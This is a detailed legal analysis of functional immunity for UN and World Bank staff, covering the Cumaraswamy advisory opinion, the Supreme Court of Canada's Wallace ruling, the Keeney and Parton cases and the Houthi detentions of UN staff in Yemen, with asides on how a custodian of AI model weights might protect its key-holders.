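Annan sent a Canadian lawyer, Yves Fortier, to Kuala Lumpur twice that year to negotiate. Malaysia had the four suits suspended until September but reached no settlement. It accepted that the United Nations could take the matter to the International Court of Justice under Section 30 of the General Convention. Malaysia had joined the convention in 1957 without reservations, so, unlike Romania in Mazilu's case, it had agreed in advance to treat the Court's answer as decisive.

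### The arguments for and against exclusive authority

In its written statement, the United Nations asked the Court to hold that the Secretary-General has exclusive authority to decide whether an act was official, subject only to the convention's procedures for disputes. It argued that, as the organization's chief administrative officer, he knows what he has asked its staff and experts to do. If national judges could decide the point, the same conduct might be official in one country and private in another, and an expert investigating a country's courts would depend on those courts for protection. The United Nations also pointed to long practice. In 1981 the General Assembly had noted the Secretary-General's claim to this authority without objecting.

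The United Nations argued that none of this put its people above the law. The Secretary-General does not assert immunity for private acts, and his duty to waive immunity guards against abuse. A government that disagrees with him can go to the International Court of Justice.

Malaysia accepted that Cumaraswamy was an expert on mission and that Section 22 protected him even in his own country. But Section 22 covers only words spoken "in the course of the performance" of a mission, and whether he had spoken in that capacity was a question of fact. Section 23 mentions the Secretary-General's opinion only in connection with waiver. Malaysia complained that the Secretary-General had given no reasons for his finding, and that he wanted a short note to end private lawsuits that its constitution gave the courts jurisdiction over. Malaysia argued that the minister would disrespect the judges if he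 simply repeated the finding as conclusive.

Malaysia had the stronger argument about the text, since neither section expressly says who decides whether an act was official. But leaving the question for trial would make the immunity nearly worthless, because the expert would have to go through the proceedings it is supposed to protect him from. Malaysia also weakened its point about respect for its judges by quoting, in its own statement, the scholar Wilfred Jenks, who had suggested in 1961 that courts might accept a certificate from their own government as conclusive proof that an act was official.

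### The question the Court answered

Annan proposed that the Economic and Social Council ask the Court two questions. The first was whether he had exclusive authority, subject only to Section 30, to determine that words were spoken in the course of a mission. The second was whether a government must then give effect to the immunity in its courts, and pay the costs and damages if it fails to.

After informal consultations, the Council adopted a different text without a vote on 5 August 1998. In it, the Council asked the Court whether Section 22 applied to Cumaraswamy in the circumstances of the case, and what Malaysia's legal obligations were. Malaysia's observer did not object to the wording at the meeting, but the Government of Malaysia (1999) later told the Court that it had never consented to the change.

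The change mattered to Malaysia because the new wording let the Court decide for itself whether the interview was official. If the Court had answered the original question and rejected the Secretary-General's exclusive authority, Malaysian judges could have decided that. Malaysia's solicitor general tried to keep the issue from the Court by arguing that "applicability" meant only whether Section 22 could apply to a person like Cumaraswamy, not how it applied to the interview. The Court disagreed. It held that only the Council could formulate the question and noted that the Council had not adopted the Secretary-General's version.

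The Court therefore did not endorse the Secretary-General's exclusive authority to decide whether an act was official, although the United Nations had asked it to. Under the Court's weaker rule, a national court can set the Secretary-General's finding aside, but only in rare cases.

### From the pivotal role to the duty to pay costs

The Court's main reasoning, in paragraphs 50 to 67 of the opinion, starts from the Secretary-General's "pivotal role". He has the authority and responsibility to protect the organization's agents, so he is the one who assesses whether they acted within their functions and, if they did, asserts their immunity. The Court derived this from the 1949 *Reparation* opinion and from Section 23, under which the immunity exists for the organization's benefit.

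The judges then examined the Secretary-General's finding. Whether an agent was acting in the course of a mission depends on the facts of each case. Special rapporteurs commonly spoke to the press about their investigations, as the High Commissioner for Human Rights had confirmed by letter. Samuels had identified Cumaraswamy by his United Nations title. The Commission had known of the lawsuits when it extended his mandate for three years in April 1997, which it presumably would not have done if it thought he had exceeded that mandate. The Court declined to judge whether he had chosen his words well. It concluded that the Secretary-General had "correctly found" that the interview was part of the mission. That wording implies that the Court could have found him wrong.

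The Court held that a government must immediately notify its courts of any finding by the Secretary-General about an agent's immunity, because the finding creates a presumption that courts can set aside only for "the most compelling reasons". Malaysia breached this duty when its government did not transmit the finding and its minister left it out of his certificate. The Court restated the presumption for both officials and premises in its 2025 opinion on Israel.

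Courts must also decide a claim of immunity promptly, before they turn to the rest of the case. The Malaysian courts had not done so, and had charged Cumaraswamy costs while the question was still open. Malaysia was responsible for this too, because international law treats the conduct of any state organ, including an independent court, as the conduct of the state.

Immunity also meant that Cumaraswamy had to be held "financially harmless" for any costs that the Malaysian courts imposed on him. The Court treated compensation as a separate question from immunity. The United Nations may have to pay for damage its agents cause in their official capacity, but claimants must seek payment through the procedures that Section 29 requires, not in a national court. The Court also warned agents to take care not to exceed their functions.

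| What the Court held on 29 April 1999 | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Section 22 applied to Cumaraswamy | 14 to 1 | Koroma |
| He was immune from legal process over the interview | 14 to 1 | Koroma |
| The government had to inform its courts of the Secretary-General's finding | 13 to 2 | Oda, Koroma |
| The courts had to decide on immunity first, and quickly | 14 to 1 | Koroma |
| He must not bear any costs the Malaysian courts imposed | Unanimous | None |
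| The government must pass the opinion on to its courts | 13 to 2 | Oda, Koroma |

A summary by the International Court of Justice sets out the separate views of four judges. Christopher Weeramantry, the vice-president, came closest to the United Nations' position. He stressed the importance of treating the Secretary-General's finding as conclusive, so that rapporteurs would have the same protection in every country. Shigeru Oda agreed that Cumaraswamy was immune but thought the majority had focused too much on the Secretary-General's powers. He thought Malaysia was responsible for failing to secure the immunity, whether or not its government had forwarded a document. Francisco Rezek went further than the majority, arguing that a government must do more than notify its courts and should press for the immunity with every means it uses to defend its own interests before them.

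Abdul Koroma, the only judge to dissent on the immunity itself, objected to the Court's method. He thought it had avoided the real question and should have investigated for itself whether Cumaraswamy spoke in the course of his mission. Instead, it had relied on the findings of other United Nations bodies, which he thought deserved respect but were not conclusive. The criticism has some force, even though the majority gave reasons of its own. The weightiest of these were the practice of other rapporteurs and the Commission's decision to keep Cumaraswamy as rapporteur, and both came from within the organization.

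### What the Malaysian courts did next

Malaysia's attorney-general and foreign minister passed the opinion on to the courts, according to Malaysiakini's *Param's UN immunity appeal judgment postponed*. But a High Court registrar refused to strike out the suit by Insas and Megapolitan, ruling that the opinion did not bind his court. Cumaraswamy was still a defendant even though the government had done what the majority required, so Rezek's stricter duty would have suited the situation better.

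The registrar's view had some basis, because in Malaysia, as in Britain, a treaty has no force in the courts until legislation gives it effect. The Court had also said that its opinion was decisive only because Section 30 made it so. But Section 30 binds Malaysia as a state, and Malaysia could not honour it if its courts kept hearing the suits.

On appeal, Judge R.K. Nathan held on 7 July 2000, in *Insas Bhd and Another v. Dato' Param Cumaraswamy* (2000), that the opinion did bind the Malaysian courts. He struck out the suit but ordered each side to bear its own costs. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers* (Cumaraswamy, 2001) gives his reasons for the costs order. Nathan accused Cumaraswamy of making damaging statements without hearing the other side and of ignoring the meaning of the word "impartial". He also thought the Commission should have chosen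 a foreigner to comment on Malaysia's judges. Cumaraswamy objected that Nathan had heard no argument on costs and had no evidence on the merits.

The International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ welcomes decision to uphold immunity of UN Special Rapporteur* (2000) called the ruling on costs "partisan rather than judicial". Annan protested to Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad that the rapporteur's mandate was worldwide and obliged him to investigate Malaysia too. Cumaraswamy followed legal advice not to appeal.

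Three suits remained. In March 2001 another High Court judge, Hamid Said, indicated that he did not think the opinion bound him, and the MBf companies' suit moved towards a hearing. Lingam then filed notice to withdraw on 22 May, followed by Tan and his companies the next day and the MBf companies soon afterwards, according to Malaysiakini's *Last of defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn*.

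The Secretary-General gave a different account in the United Nations' *Letter dated 2002/04/26 from the Secretary-General to the President* (2002), reporting that the High Court had dismissed the remaining suits on 7 July 2001 in accordance with the opinion. The court may have formally closed them after the plaintiffs withdrew. He also stated that Malaysia should reimburse the United Nations $118,145.91 for legal expenses, which remained unpaid three years after a unanimous ruling on costs.

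The wording of that ruling may have contributed to the problem. It covered costs that the Malaysian courts "imposed" on Cumaraswamy, and a government could argue that Nathan imposed no costs when he left each side to pay its own lawyers. A custodian of model weights could avoid this argument if its host agreed to reimburse the full cost of defending a key-holder whose immunity the courts should have recognized.

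The same plaintiffs also sued the lawyer Tommy Thomas and the law firm Skrine over the article. Neither had immunity to claim, and both settled out of court. Their insurers paid an undisclosed sum, according to Malaysiakini. Cumaraswamy paid the plaintiffs no damages, but he spent more than four years as a defendant.

### What might count as a compelling reason

The Court gave no example of a reason compelling enough to set the presumption aside, but some reasons clearly fall short. The Court refused to assess how apt Cumaraswamy's words were, so an agent's words may be harsh or mistaken and still be official. It also does not matter that an expert is unpaid or works part-time. Even Nathan, who thought the rapporteur was biased, did not treat bias as a reason to deny him immunity.

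An error of fact is a better reason for a court to disregard the Secretary-General's finding. A court would have good reason to do so if he certified an interview as official because he believed the speaker still held a mandate that had expired, or if an official had lied to him about what she did.

An expert's immunity might also depend on what he says. Judge Rosalyn Higgins asked the United Nations whether an expert who answers questions as special rapporteur is immune whatever he says. The International Court of Justice's *Verbatim Record* (1998) gives the 10 December reply of Hans Corell, the UN's chief lawyer. He accepted that remarks could be "so egregious" that they fell outside the mandate, whatever the expert believed, but maintained that this was for the Secretary-General to decide, subject to review by the Court.

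A finding that an act was official would also be weaker if the body that gave the expert the task disapproved of the act. Corell described how the Commission had expressed "indignation" in 1997 at a passage about Islam in a report by its special rapporteur on racism, who then deleted the sentence. If the Commission had reacted that way to Cumaraswamy's interview, the Court would have lost one of its main reasons for upholding the finding.

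The opinion does not settle whether national security could be a compelling reason. National security would be the most likely argument against a key-holder, and a government might add that its evidence was too secret to show anyone. If a bare assertion like that were enough, the presumption would not protect anyone from a determined host. A custodian could ask for a clause in its headquarters agreement that rules out such assertions.

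National judges decide first whether a reason is compelling, since they must give the finding "the greatest weight". If they set it aside wrongly, the state is responsible, and the United Nations can ask for another advisory opinion. In Cumaraswamy's case, the opinion came 22 months after the High Court's refusal, and a Malaysian judge applied it 14 months later. Suspending the lawsuits limited the harm in the meantime. A court order to disclose a key would do its harm as soon as the custodian obeyed it, so a host would have to agree to suspend such orders automatically once she asserted immunity.

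The presumption also helps only those whom the Secretary-General chooses to protect. In its written statement, the United Nations described the arrest of a member of its trust fund for victims of slavery, without naming the person's country. The charges included taking part in an unauthorized organization that campaigned against alleged slavery there. The Secretary-General demanded access to the prisoner and, after gaining it, concluded that the campaigning was not part of the person's work for the fund, so he did not assert immunity for it.

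Section 22 bars states from arresting experts on mission, whatever the charge. But the United Nations told the Court that every protection in the section, including the bar on arrest, is "strictly functional". If a state arrests an expert for something unconnected with the mission, the organization may therefore give less help than the text suggests.

### What someone harmed by an official act can do

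If immunity ends a lawsuit, a person with a genuine grievance needs another way to pursue it. Section 29 is meant to provide one, but Malaysia pointed out that it mentions only officials, not experts. On that reading, the companies suing Cumaraswamy might have had no remedy.

Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin asked the United Nations what the plaintiffs could do if it won. Corell answered that the organization also applied Section 29 to experts, because they are its agents. He said that since the Secretary-General had found the interview to be official, the United Nations was responsible for the words, and anyone who felt harmed by them could bring a claim against it. If the plaintiffs withdrew their lawsuits, the organization would try to negotiate a settlement. If that failed, it would offer a procedure such as arbitration under the UNCITRAL rules.

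This only partly answers the charge that immunity leaves victims with nothing. The United Nations had no standing body to hear such claims. Corell explained that a permanent tribunal would be impractical because claims could arise in any of 185 member states and from countless kinds of events. He said the organization settled most of them by negotiation. A claimant therefore had to negotiate with the party he blamed instead of suing it, and no national court could compel the United Nations to arbitrate if it delayed.

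National judges may be more willing to accept an immunity if they know the claimant can take the claim elsewhere. A custodian could help its key-holders by agreeing in advance to arbitration with every company that deposits weights. Those agreements would not cover outsiders harmed by a release, so the custodian's founding treaty would have to name a tribunal and let them bring a case there without the custodian's consent.

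## World Bank investigators in Canada and subpoenas for testimony and documents

Cumaraswamy was sued, but courts can also put pressure on officials whom nobody is suing or prosecuting, by ordering them to testify or produce documents. In Canada, four men facing a bribery charge demanded testimony and files from World Bank investigators whose information had helped the police build the case. The dispute led to the Supreme Court of Canada's *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016), a strong ruling in favour of immunity. Two American disputes, one over a witness before the Senate and one over papers that an investigator kept when he resigned, had less clear results.

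### The Padma Bridge charges

In 2010 four whistleblowers e-mailed the World Bank about the Padma Bridge, a $2.9 billion project in Bangladesh that the Bank was helping to finance. They alleged that representatives of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company bidding to supervise the construction, were planning to bribe Bangladeshi officials for the contract. The Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency, which investigates fraud and corruption in Bank-financed projects, looked into the tips and shared e-mails and other findings with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. According to *Foreign Corruption*, an account of the case by the law firm McMillan, the Bank also withdrew a $1.2 billion credit and barred the company from its projects for ten years.

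The police used the Bank's information, along with some of their own, to get a judge's permission for wiretaps. Prosecutors then charged three former SNC-Lavalin employees, Kevin Wallace, Ramesh Shah and Mohammad Ismail, with bribing foreign public officials. They brought the same charge against Zulfiquar Bhuiyan, who had allegedly represented a Bangladeshi official.

The four men tried to have the wiretap evidence excluded. They wanted to know what the Bank had told the police, but the lead police officer had made no handwritten notes and had lost his electronic documents in a computer failure, according to the law firm Steptoe. The defence therefore subpoenaed two of the Bank's senior investigators, who did not appear. The Bank sent nobody to the hearing and filed no evidence (Gowling WLG, *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada*, 2016), so the Canadian prosecutor had to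 assert immunity on its behalf.

### The trial judge's order

On 23 December 2014, Judge Nordheimer of the Ontario Superior Court upheld the subpoenas and ordered the Bank to produce some of the records. He would review them before the defence saw any, according to the registrar's summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *World Bank Group v. Kevin Wallace, et al*.

He held that the Bank had implicitly waived its immunity by deliberately helping to bring about a prosecution because it served the Bank's aim of keeping corruption out of its projects. He reasoned that if the Bank wanted that benefit, it had to accept the burdens that came with it, including the rules on disclosure to the defence. He also remarked on the "measure of disrespect" shown by the Bank's absence, which had left him with little evidence about why it needed the immunity.

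Under this reasoning, any of the 158 referrals that the Bank's investigators had made to authorities in 62 countries since July 2009 might count as a waiver. Global Compliance News' *The World Bank Avoids Peril in Its Efforts to Foster International Anti-Corruption* (2016) reports that the Bank cut back its referrals to every enforcement agency while it appealed.

The appeal went directly to the Supreme Court, where the prosecution supported the Bank. Six other international organizations, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also supported the Bank, as did the anti-corruption group Transparency International, which stressed the protection of whistleblowers. On 29 April 2016 the nine judges unanimously set the order aside.

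### Archives that no court can order open

The Bank's immunities come from the founding treaties of two of its institutions, which Canada has written into its own law. One provision makes their archives "inviolable". Another gives officers and employees functional immunity, which the institution can waive. This immunity is worded almost identically to Section 18(a) of the General Convention, so a lawyer for a United Nations official could cite the ruling, although it does not interpret that Convention.

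The Supreme Court of Canada first held that the investigators' unit is part of the Bank, even though it works independently of the rest. The Court also held that the Bank need not prove in each case that it needs an immunity to do its work. It called the immunities "absolute" in this sense, although employees are still immune only for official acts.

One issue in the appeal was whether "archives" covered only historical documents. The judges read the word to mean the whole collection of stored documents, including current ones, so it covered the investigators' working files.

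They read "inviolable" just as broadly, as freedom from any act of interference. Inviolability therefore bars a court from ordering the Bank to produce a document, as well as the police from searching for or seizing it. Otherwise a state could easily get around the protection by having a judge order staff to hand over the files, without entering the building.

If the Bank copies a document and sends it outside, the copy is no longer part of the archives and loses their protection, though the original keeps it. The e-mails that the Bank gave to the Canadian police were therefore subject to the ordinary rules on what prosecutors must disclose. A custodian that had to satisfy a host's inspectors would do better to show them documents on its own premises than to send copies to a ministry.

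### Testimony and implied waiver

Nobody disputed that the two investigators had dealt with the police in their official capacity. The court still had to decide whether their immunity covered a subpoena and, if so, whether the Bank had waived it. It held that immunity from legal process covers a summons to testify as well as lawsuits and prosecutions. According to Gowling WLG, the immunity is meant to prevent states from harassing international officials through court proceedings, which a state can do to a witness as easily as to a defendant.

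The treaties allow the Bank to waive staff immunity but do not state that a waiver must be express. Judge Nordheimer had relied on an implied waiver. The Supreme Court inferred a requirement of express waiver from the purpose of the treaties. If conduct alone could waive immunity, courts in every member state would have to examine the Bank's actions and would reach different answers. The Bank would also have reason to stop helping the police, as its cutback in referrals had already shown.

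The immunity of the archives is stricter still, because the Bank cannot waive it, even expressly. The Bank may choose to release documents, but no court can treat the release of some as consent to produce others.

The United Nations' own convention has the same gap for staff. Section 2 requires any waiver of the organization's immunity to be express, but Section 20, on officials, does not use the word. A custodian has to cooperate with the host's police in ordinary matters, such as a theft by an employee, and would not want this to expose its key-holders to questioning. It could ask for a clause in its headquarters agreement requiring any waiver to be in writing.

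### The fair-trial objection

The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) intervened to argue for implied waiver. Its *World Bank Wallace Factum* (2016) relies on the right to make "full answer and defence", which in Canada includes access to material that might help the accused. The factum argues that an organization that investigates people, starts a prosecution and offers to assist it should not be able to withhold its files from them just by asserting immunity, since the files could contain evidence of innocence that only the organization would know about.

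This is a serious objection, because the Bank chose what to give the police. Steptoe would have preferred an immunity that depended on good faith, with a clear rule that deliberately sharing information with a state waives it. But national courts would then have to decide whether the Bank acted in good faith, and the immunity is meant to protect the Bank from those courts.

In partial answer to the objection, the judges held that the order was wrong under ordinary Canadian law even if the Bank had no immunity. A challenge to a wiretap concerns what the officer who swore the supporting affidavit knew or ought to have known, not whether his statements later turn out to be false. The accused therefore had to show that the Bank's files were reasonably likely to help establish what the officer knew or ought to have known, and the officer had never consulted those files. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC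 strikes down subpoena of World Bank employees* (2016) quotes the court's conclusion that the accused had not shown it was "unreasonable for [the officer] to rely on the information" he received.

That answer works for a wiretap challenge, but it would not help a defendant whose guilt depended on the Bank's files. Those files would plainly be relevant, and the immunity would still prevent a court from ordering their disclosure.

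The accused still won their case after the Ontario court excluded the wiretap evidence in January 2017, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada Continues Efforts in Battling Foreign Corruption* describes. The court found that the tips amounted to "speculation, gossip, and rumour" and that the police had misled the judge who authorized the wiretaps. The prosecution then offered no evidence, and the three remaining defendants were free in February. The Wire's *Did a Canada Court Really Clear Bangladesh Officials of Corruption* notes that the ruling concerned the wiretap application and did not decide whether anyone had planned a bribe.

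The result suggests a partial remedy for the unfairness. A court that cannot compel an international organization can still exclude state evidence that depends on the organization's word. But this helps only when the state's own records show the weakness in that evidence. A defendant who never learns that the Bank holds a helpful document cannot base a request on it.

### Keeney's silence before the Senate

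Mary Jane Keeney had left the United Nations when a Senate subcommittee investigating "subversive activities" called her as a witness. It asked whether anyone in the State Department had helped her get her UN job. She replied that she could not answer because UN rules forbade staff to reveal unpublished information they knew through their position. She asked the UN Secretariat for a ruling and then answered as far as it allowed, but a jury convicted her of contempt of Congress.

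Keeney's appeal to the D.C. Circuit, *Mary Jane Keeney, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1954), produced three opinions. All three judges ordered a new trial because the jury had heard inflammatory evidence about her alleged Communist associations, but they disagreed about her right to stay silent. Judge Edgerton thought the Charter and the staff rules protected her completely. He noted that even "I don't know" would have revealed that her superiors had not told her who recommended her. Judge Danaher thought the court did not need to reach the question, and that any privilege could cover only what she had learned through her official position. Judge Prettyman's middle view became the instruction for the new trial. An answer that depended on UN files, or on information from them, was privileged and "could not legally be revealed", but she had to answer if she knew from another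 source, such as a friend, that someone at the State Department had helped her.

The United States had not yet joined the General Convention, so two of the judges based this privilege on the Charter and the staff rules alone. Their reasoning would help a United Nations custodian whose host had made reservations to the convention.

### Parton's 16,000 pages

In 2004 the United Nations set up an inquiry into its oil-for-food programme, which had let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine while it was under sanctions. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led the inquiry. Robert Parton, one of his investigators, resigned in April 2005 because he thought it was too easy on Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Parton kept about 16,000 pages of documents. He handed the documents over when a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed him, and two more congressional committees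 then issued subpoenas.

The United Nations had told Parton's lawyer that the inquiry's experts had functional immunity and that he should forward any subpoena to the organization. The United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2005) for 6 May records the spokesman saying that only the Secretary-General could lift the immunity. When a reporter asked whether immunity stops a person from testifying or handing over documents voluntarily, he replied, "I can't answer that question." Richard Goldstone, a member of the inquiry, said that Parton could not waive the immunity himself and had also signed a confidentiality agreement. Parton's lawyer answered that nobody had explicitly told his client he could defy a subpoena from Congress, according to The Washington Times (2005).

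Volcker asked Congress to withdraw the subpoenas and return the papers, warning that a leak could get witnesses killed. On 9 May the United Nations sued Parton in a federal court in Washington. Both sides agreed to a temporary order that barred him from disclosing anything more. The order did not quash the subpoenas, although Opinio Juris' *Volcker Commission Wins TRO Quashing U.S. Congressional Subpoenas* (2005) described it that way. It made no findings on the merits and did not bind members of Congress or their staff, according to a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Granting the Plaintiff's Emergency Motion* (2005). That ruling also let the United Nations inspect and copy what Parton had taken, so it could identify which confidential informants to warn. In June the judge renewed the temporary order for the fourth time, according to JURIST's *Judge extends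 TRO on release of taken Oil-for-Food inquiry documents* (2005).

The matter ended in September with a deal and no ruling on immunity. Parton would give interviews to all three committees, and the United Nations would drop its claim that he had broken the confidentiality agreement. The House committee would return the papers only after it finished its investigations and published its reports (Associated Press' *Deal Reached on Oil-For-Food Documents* (2005)).

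### Knowledge, papers and departures

A passphrase that a key-holder learned in her job would be official knowledge under either the Canadian judges' approach or Prettyman's. The Canadian approach is safer for her because she would not have to appear in court. Under Prettyman's, she would have to testify and separate official from private knowledge question by question, and she could face a contempt charge if she misjudged. A host could also use her private knowledge, for example by asking where a colleague who held another key share was spending the weekend, which she might know only because they were friends. Unlike Lavabit's, none of these cases involved an order to surrender a cryptographic key.

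Section 4 of the General Convention goes further than the Bank's treaties because it covers documents that belong to the United Nations wherever they are. Under that wording, Parton's papers stayed inviolable in his lawyer's office, even if he had copied them. If he was an expert on mission, Section 22 protected them as well. But inviolability keeps a state from taking documents by force, and Parton gave his up willingly. The United Nations had to ask a court of the host state to enforce a confidentiality agreement, and by then the host's legislature already had a set of the documents.

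Leaving the organization did not end the protection in either American case. Keeney was no longer on the staff when she invoked the privilege, and Danaher, the judge least sympathetic to her, accepted that any privilege would cover knowledge from a past position. The United Nations treated Parton as covered after he resigned, but it could no longer discipline him, and he had little reason to wait for its instructions. A custodian could reduce this risk by telling departing key-holders in writing that they remain immune for their official acts, and whom to call if they receive a subpoena.

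It could also re-encrypt the weights under a new key whenever a key-holder leaves, so that what she remembers no longer opens the current file. This would not help if the host had already copied the file encrypted under the old key.

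## United Nations staff detained in Yemen

Unlike the World Bank's investigators, who stayed free while lawyers argued about their immunity, United Nations staff in northern Yemen have been detained. The Houthis, an armed movement that seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014, were holding 73 UN staff in February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Update on the Human Rights Situation in Yemen* (2026). That is more than half of the 118 UN staff in detention worldwide the following month. All 73 were Yemenis. The Houthis accuse many of their detainees of spying and maintain that immunity does not cover it.

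### The arrests since 2021

Before the large waves of arrests, the Houthis were already holding four UN employees incommunicado, two from the UN Human Rights Office and two from other agencies. The Houthis had seized the four in 2021 and 2023 (UN News, 2024).

The wider campaign began on 31 May 2024 with arrests at Yemeni civil society groups. On 6 June, security forces seized at least 13 UN staff, including six from the Human Rights Office, along with many employees of non-governmental organizations. On 22 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to designate the Houthis a terrorist organization again. The Houthis took at least eight more UN staff in the next wave of detentions, on 23–25 January, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which interviewed 36 people about the detentions.

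The largest wave of detentions followed an Israeli strike on Sanaa on 28 August 2025, which killed the Houthi prime minister and several other ministers. Three days later the Houthis raided offices of the World Food Programme (WFP) and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, in Sanaa and the port of Hodeidah. The UN first counted 11 detained staff and then 19, including 18 Yemenis and one international employee, according to South24 Center's *Human Rights Watch says Houthi Arrests of UN Staff Escalate Humanitarian Fears* (2025). Yemen Monitor reported that the Houthis also took computers and data storage devices. Raids and arrests continued until December, and the Houthis occupied the Sanaa compound where many international staff lived.

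The Houthis held 23 UN personnel before the August raids, at least 59 by the end of October 2025, and 69, all Yemenis, by 4 January 2026. The total has changed little since February. In October 2026 the WFP counted 72 current and five former UN staff in detention, according to the Indian news outlet Patrika's *यमन में हूतियों की कैद में 77 UN कर्मचारी* (2026). Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026) put the figure at around 70 on 25 November.

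### Prosecutions and deaths in custody

The Houthis held some of the detainees for years without charge. Yemeni law gives the authorities 24 hours to refer a detainee to prosecutors, who have another 24 hours to decide on the case or release the detainee. In October 2024 the UN learned that the Houthis had referred three of its personnel for criminal prosecution, two from UNESCO and one from the Human Rights Office. In December 2025 the Houthis sent 13 detainees to their Specialized Criminal Court, including three UN employees, who may have been the same three people. Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the referral (AL-Monitor's *UN chief condemns Houthi referral of some detained UN staff to court* (2025)). One of the three was a human rights officer whom the Houthis had arrested in November 2021.

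The latest prosecutions began on 18 August 2026. Since then the Houthis have sent at least eight people for trial on espionage-related charges punishable by death, according to Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026). Patrika lists them as two UN employees, one UN consultant and five people who had worked with civil society groups.

The consultant, Ali Al-Mudhwahi, is a doctor who worked for UNICEF and advised the Houthis' own health ministry. He told his wife by telephone that his captors had tortured him and kept him in solitary confinement. She said they had tried to make him confess that vaccines were "nothing but espionage tools" and that the World Health Organization had recruited him as a spy (Human Rights Watch, *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen*, 2026). Activists in Sanaa told Arab News that prosecutors questioned him for a second time on 26 August (*Houthis question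 4 abducted aid, UN staff amid torture fears*, 2026).

A conviction for spying could lead to execution, because Yemeni law makes death the mandatory sentence. Amnesty International's *Yemen* (2024) describes scores of unfair trials on such charges before the Specialized Criminal Court since 2015. In November 2025 the court sentenced 17 people to death by public firing squad, although a lawyer for some of them told reporters they could appeal. None of the defendants worked for the UN.

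Two UN employees had died in Houthi custody by early November 2026. A WFP worker arrested in January 2025 died on 11 February that year. The Houthis had held the other, Mohammad el Shami of the Human Rights Office, since 6 June 2024 and did not let him contact his family. His relatives learned on 30 October 2026 that he had died more than a month earlier, and were not told the cause. The UN spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said the circumstances raised serious concerns about possible ill-treatment and demanded an independent investigation (Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026)).

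Xinhua also reported that the Houthis had released the body. But The Jerusalem Post reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still demanding its return on 13 November (*UN human rights chief calls on Houthis to return body*). El Shami's family said that the Houthis had agreed in principle to an investigation. On 2 December Hans Grundberg, the UN envoy for Yemen, condemned the death of a UN worker in Houthi custody (Massoud, 2026, *UN envoy says Yemen war has entered 'downward spiral'*).

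### The Houthi case and the UN's reply

Days after the August 2025 raids, the Houthi foreign ministry said that it respected the General Convention but that "these immunities do not protect espionage activities or those who engage in them" (The National's *Houthis accuse UN of using legal immunity to shield spies* (2025)). It described the arrests as legal measures against spy cells involved in crimes, including the killing of the prime minister. It also accused the UN of bias for condemning the arrests but not the Israeli attack.

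The movement's leader, Abdulmalik al-Houthi, made the most specific accusation in a televised speech on 16 October 2025. He claimed that a cell within the WFP had played a key role in the Israeli strike on the ministers, and that aid organizations had received equipment of the kind intelligence agencies use. The acting foreign minister, Abdulwahid Abu Ras, told Reuters that the security agencies had acted "under full judicial supervision" and that trials would follow (The Algemeiner's *Houthis Say Detained UN Staff to Face Trial Over Israeli Attack* (2025)). Virgin Radio Dubai put the number of UN staff facing trial at 43 in its headline for the story, but the prosecutions reported since then have involved far fewer.

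The UN has consistently denied that its staff were spying. Dujarric called the allegations disturbing and dangerous and insisted that UN premises were inviolable (Arab News, *UN rejects Houthi espionage allegations as ‘disturbing’ and dangerous*). Türk said his colleague before the court faced "fabricated charges of espionage connected to his work" (Newsday).

The Houthis have published little to support their accusations. In June 2024 they announced that they had discovered a spy network and broadcast videos of detainees confessing. As evidence, the videos included letters from employers, including the US embassy, recommending the detainees for jobs and visas. Human Rights Watch could not verify the letters but saw nothing in them that pointed to espionage. The confessions are weak evidence because the detainees had been held without outside contact, and UN experts have verified earlier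 cases in which the Houthis used torture to extract written confessions.

Abu Ras's claim of judicial supervision is also doubtful. Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed documents in which Houthi prosecutors directed the security service to let families visit detainees, but the families still could not see them.

### How an espionage charge gets around functional immunity

As a general matter of law, the Houthi ministry is right that functional immunity does not cover spying for a foreign state, because no UN job includes it. But this lets the Houthis arrest an official for her work and still claim to respect the General Convention, by describing her official acts as a private crime.

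An espionage charge suits this purpose better than most because ordinary aid work can closely resemble spying. Aid workers survey villages, record who is hungry and where, find out which roads are open, and send the results to a headquarters abroad that reports to donor governments. A prosecutor can describe these same acts as gathering information for a foreign power, without having to invent a separate event as he would for a customs offence.

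Functional immunity should hold when the alleged crime is the official's work itself. If Al-Mudhwahi's alleged espionage consisted of promoting vaccines, he was doing his job, and calling it espionage does not make it a private act. Türk's phrase "connected to his work" supports the same conclusion, because a charge that arises from official work is legal process over official acts.

The accusation that WFP employees guided an Israeli strike is harder to answer with immunity. If it were true, the act would not be official and Section 18 would not protect it. The UN can deny that it happened, and a national court should accept the Secretary-General's finding on an official's acts unless it has the most compelling reasons not to. But that presumption protects staff only if the court is willing to apply it. Diplomatic immunity would avoid the dispute over whether the act was official, though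 Akay was imprisoned despite having it.

The Houthis arrested al-Mudhwahi even though he might have had stronger protection than the staff. He was a consultant, and a consultant can be an expert on mission, whom Section 22 expressly protects from arrest.

A key-holder would be easy to accuse of espionage because her job would be to keep a secret from the host and, on the agreed day, help release something the host might regard as a national security asset. A custodian could ask for a headquarters agreement that lists these tasks as official acts. Charging her with one of them would then contradict an agreement the host government had signed.

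### Why the detainees are Yemeni

Section 18 makes no distinction by nationality, but the Houthis have treated Yemeni and international staff differently. They held the Yemenis for months or years, while the one international employee seized in August 2025 was no longer in the count by January. UN agencies employ mostly local people in the field, which explains part of the imbalance but cannot explain why all 73 detainees were Yemeni.

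The UN can send foreign employees home, and their governments can press for their release if they are detained. Yemeni employees are already in their home country, as are their families. Many Yemeni aid workers have fled to the south or abroad, but the Houthis have made many UN employees who stayed sign papers promising not to leave. The recognized Yemeni government, which would ordinarily protect its citizens, does not control the prisons.

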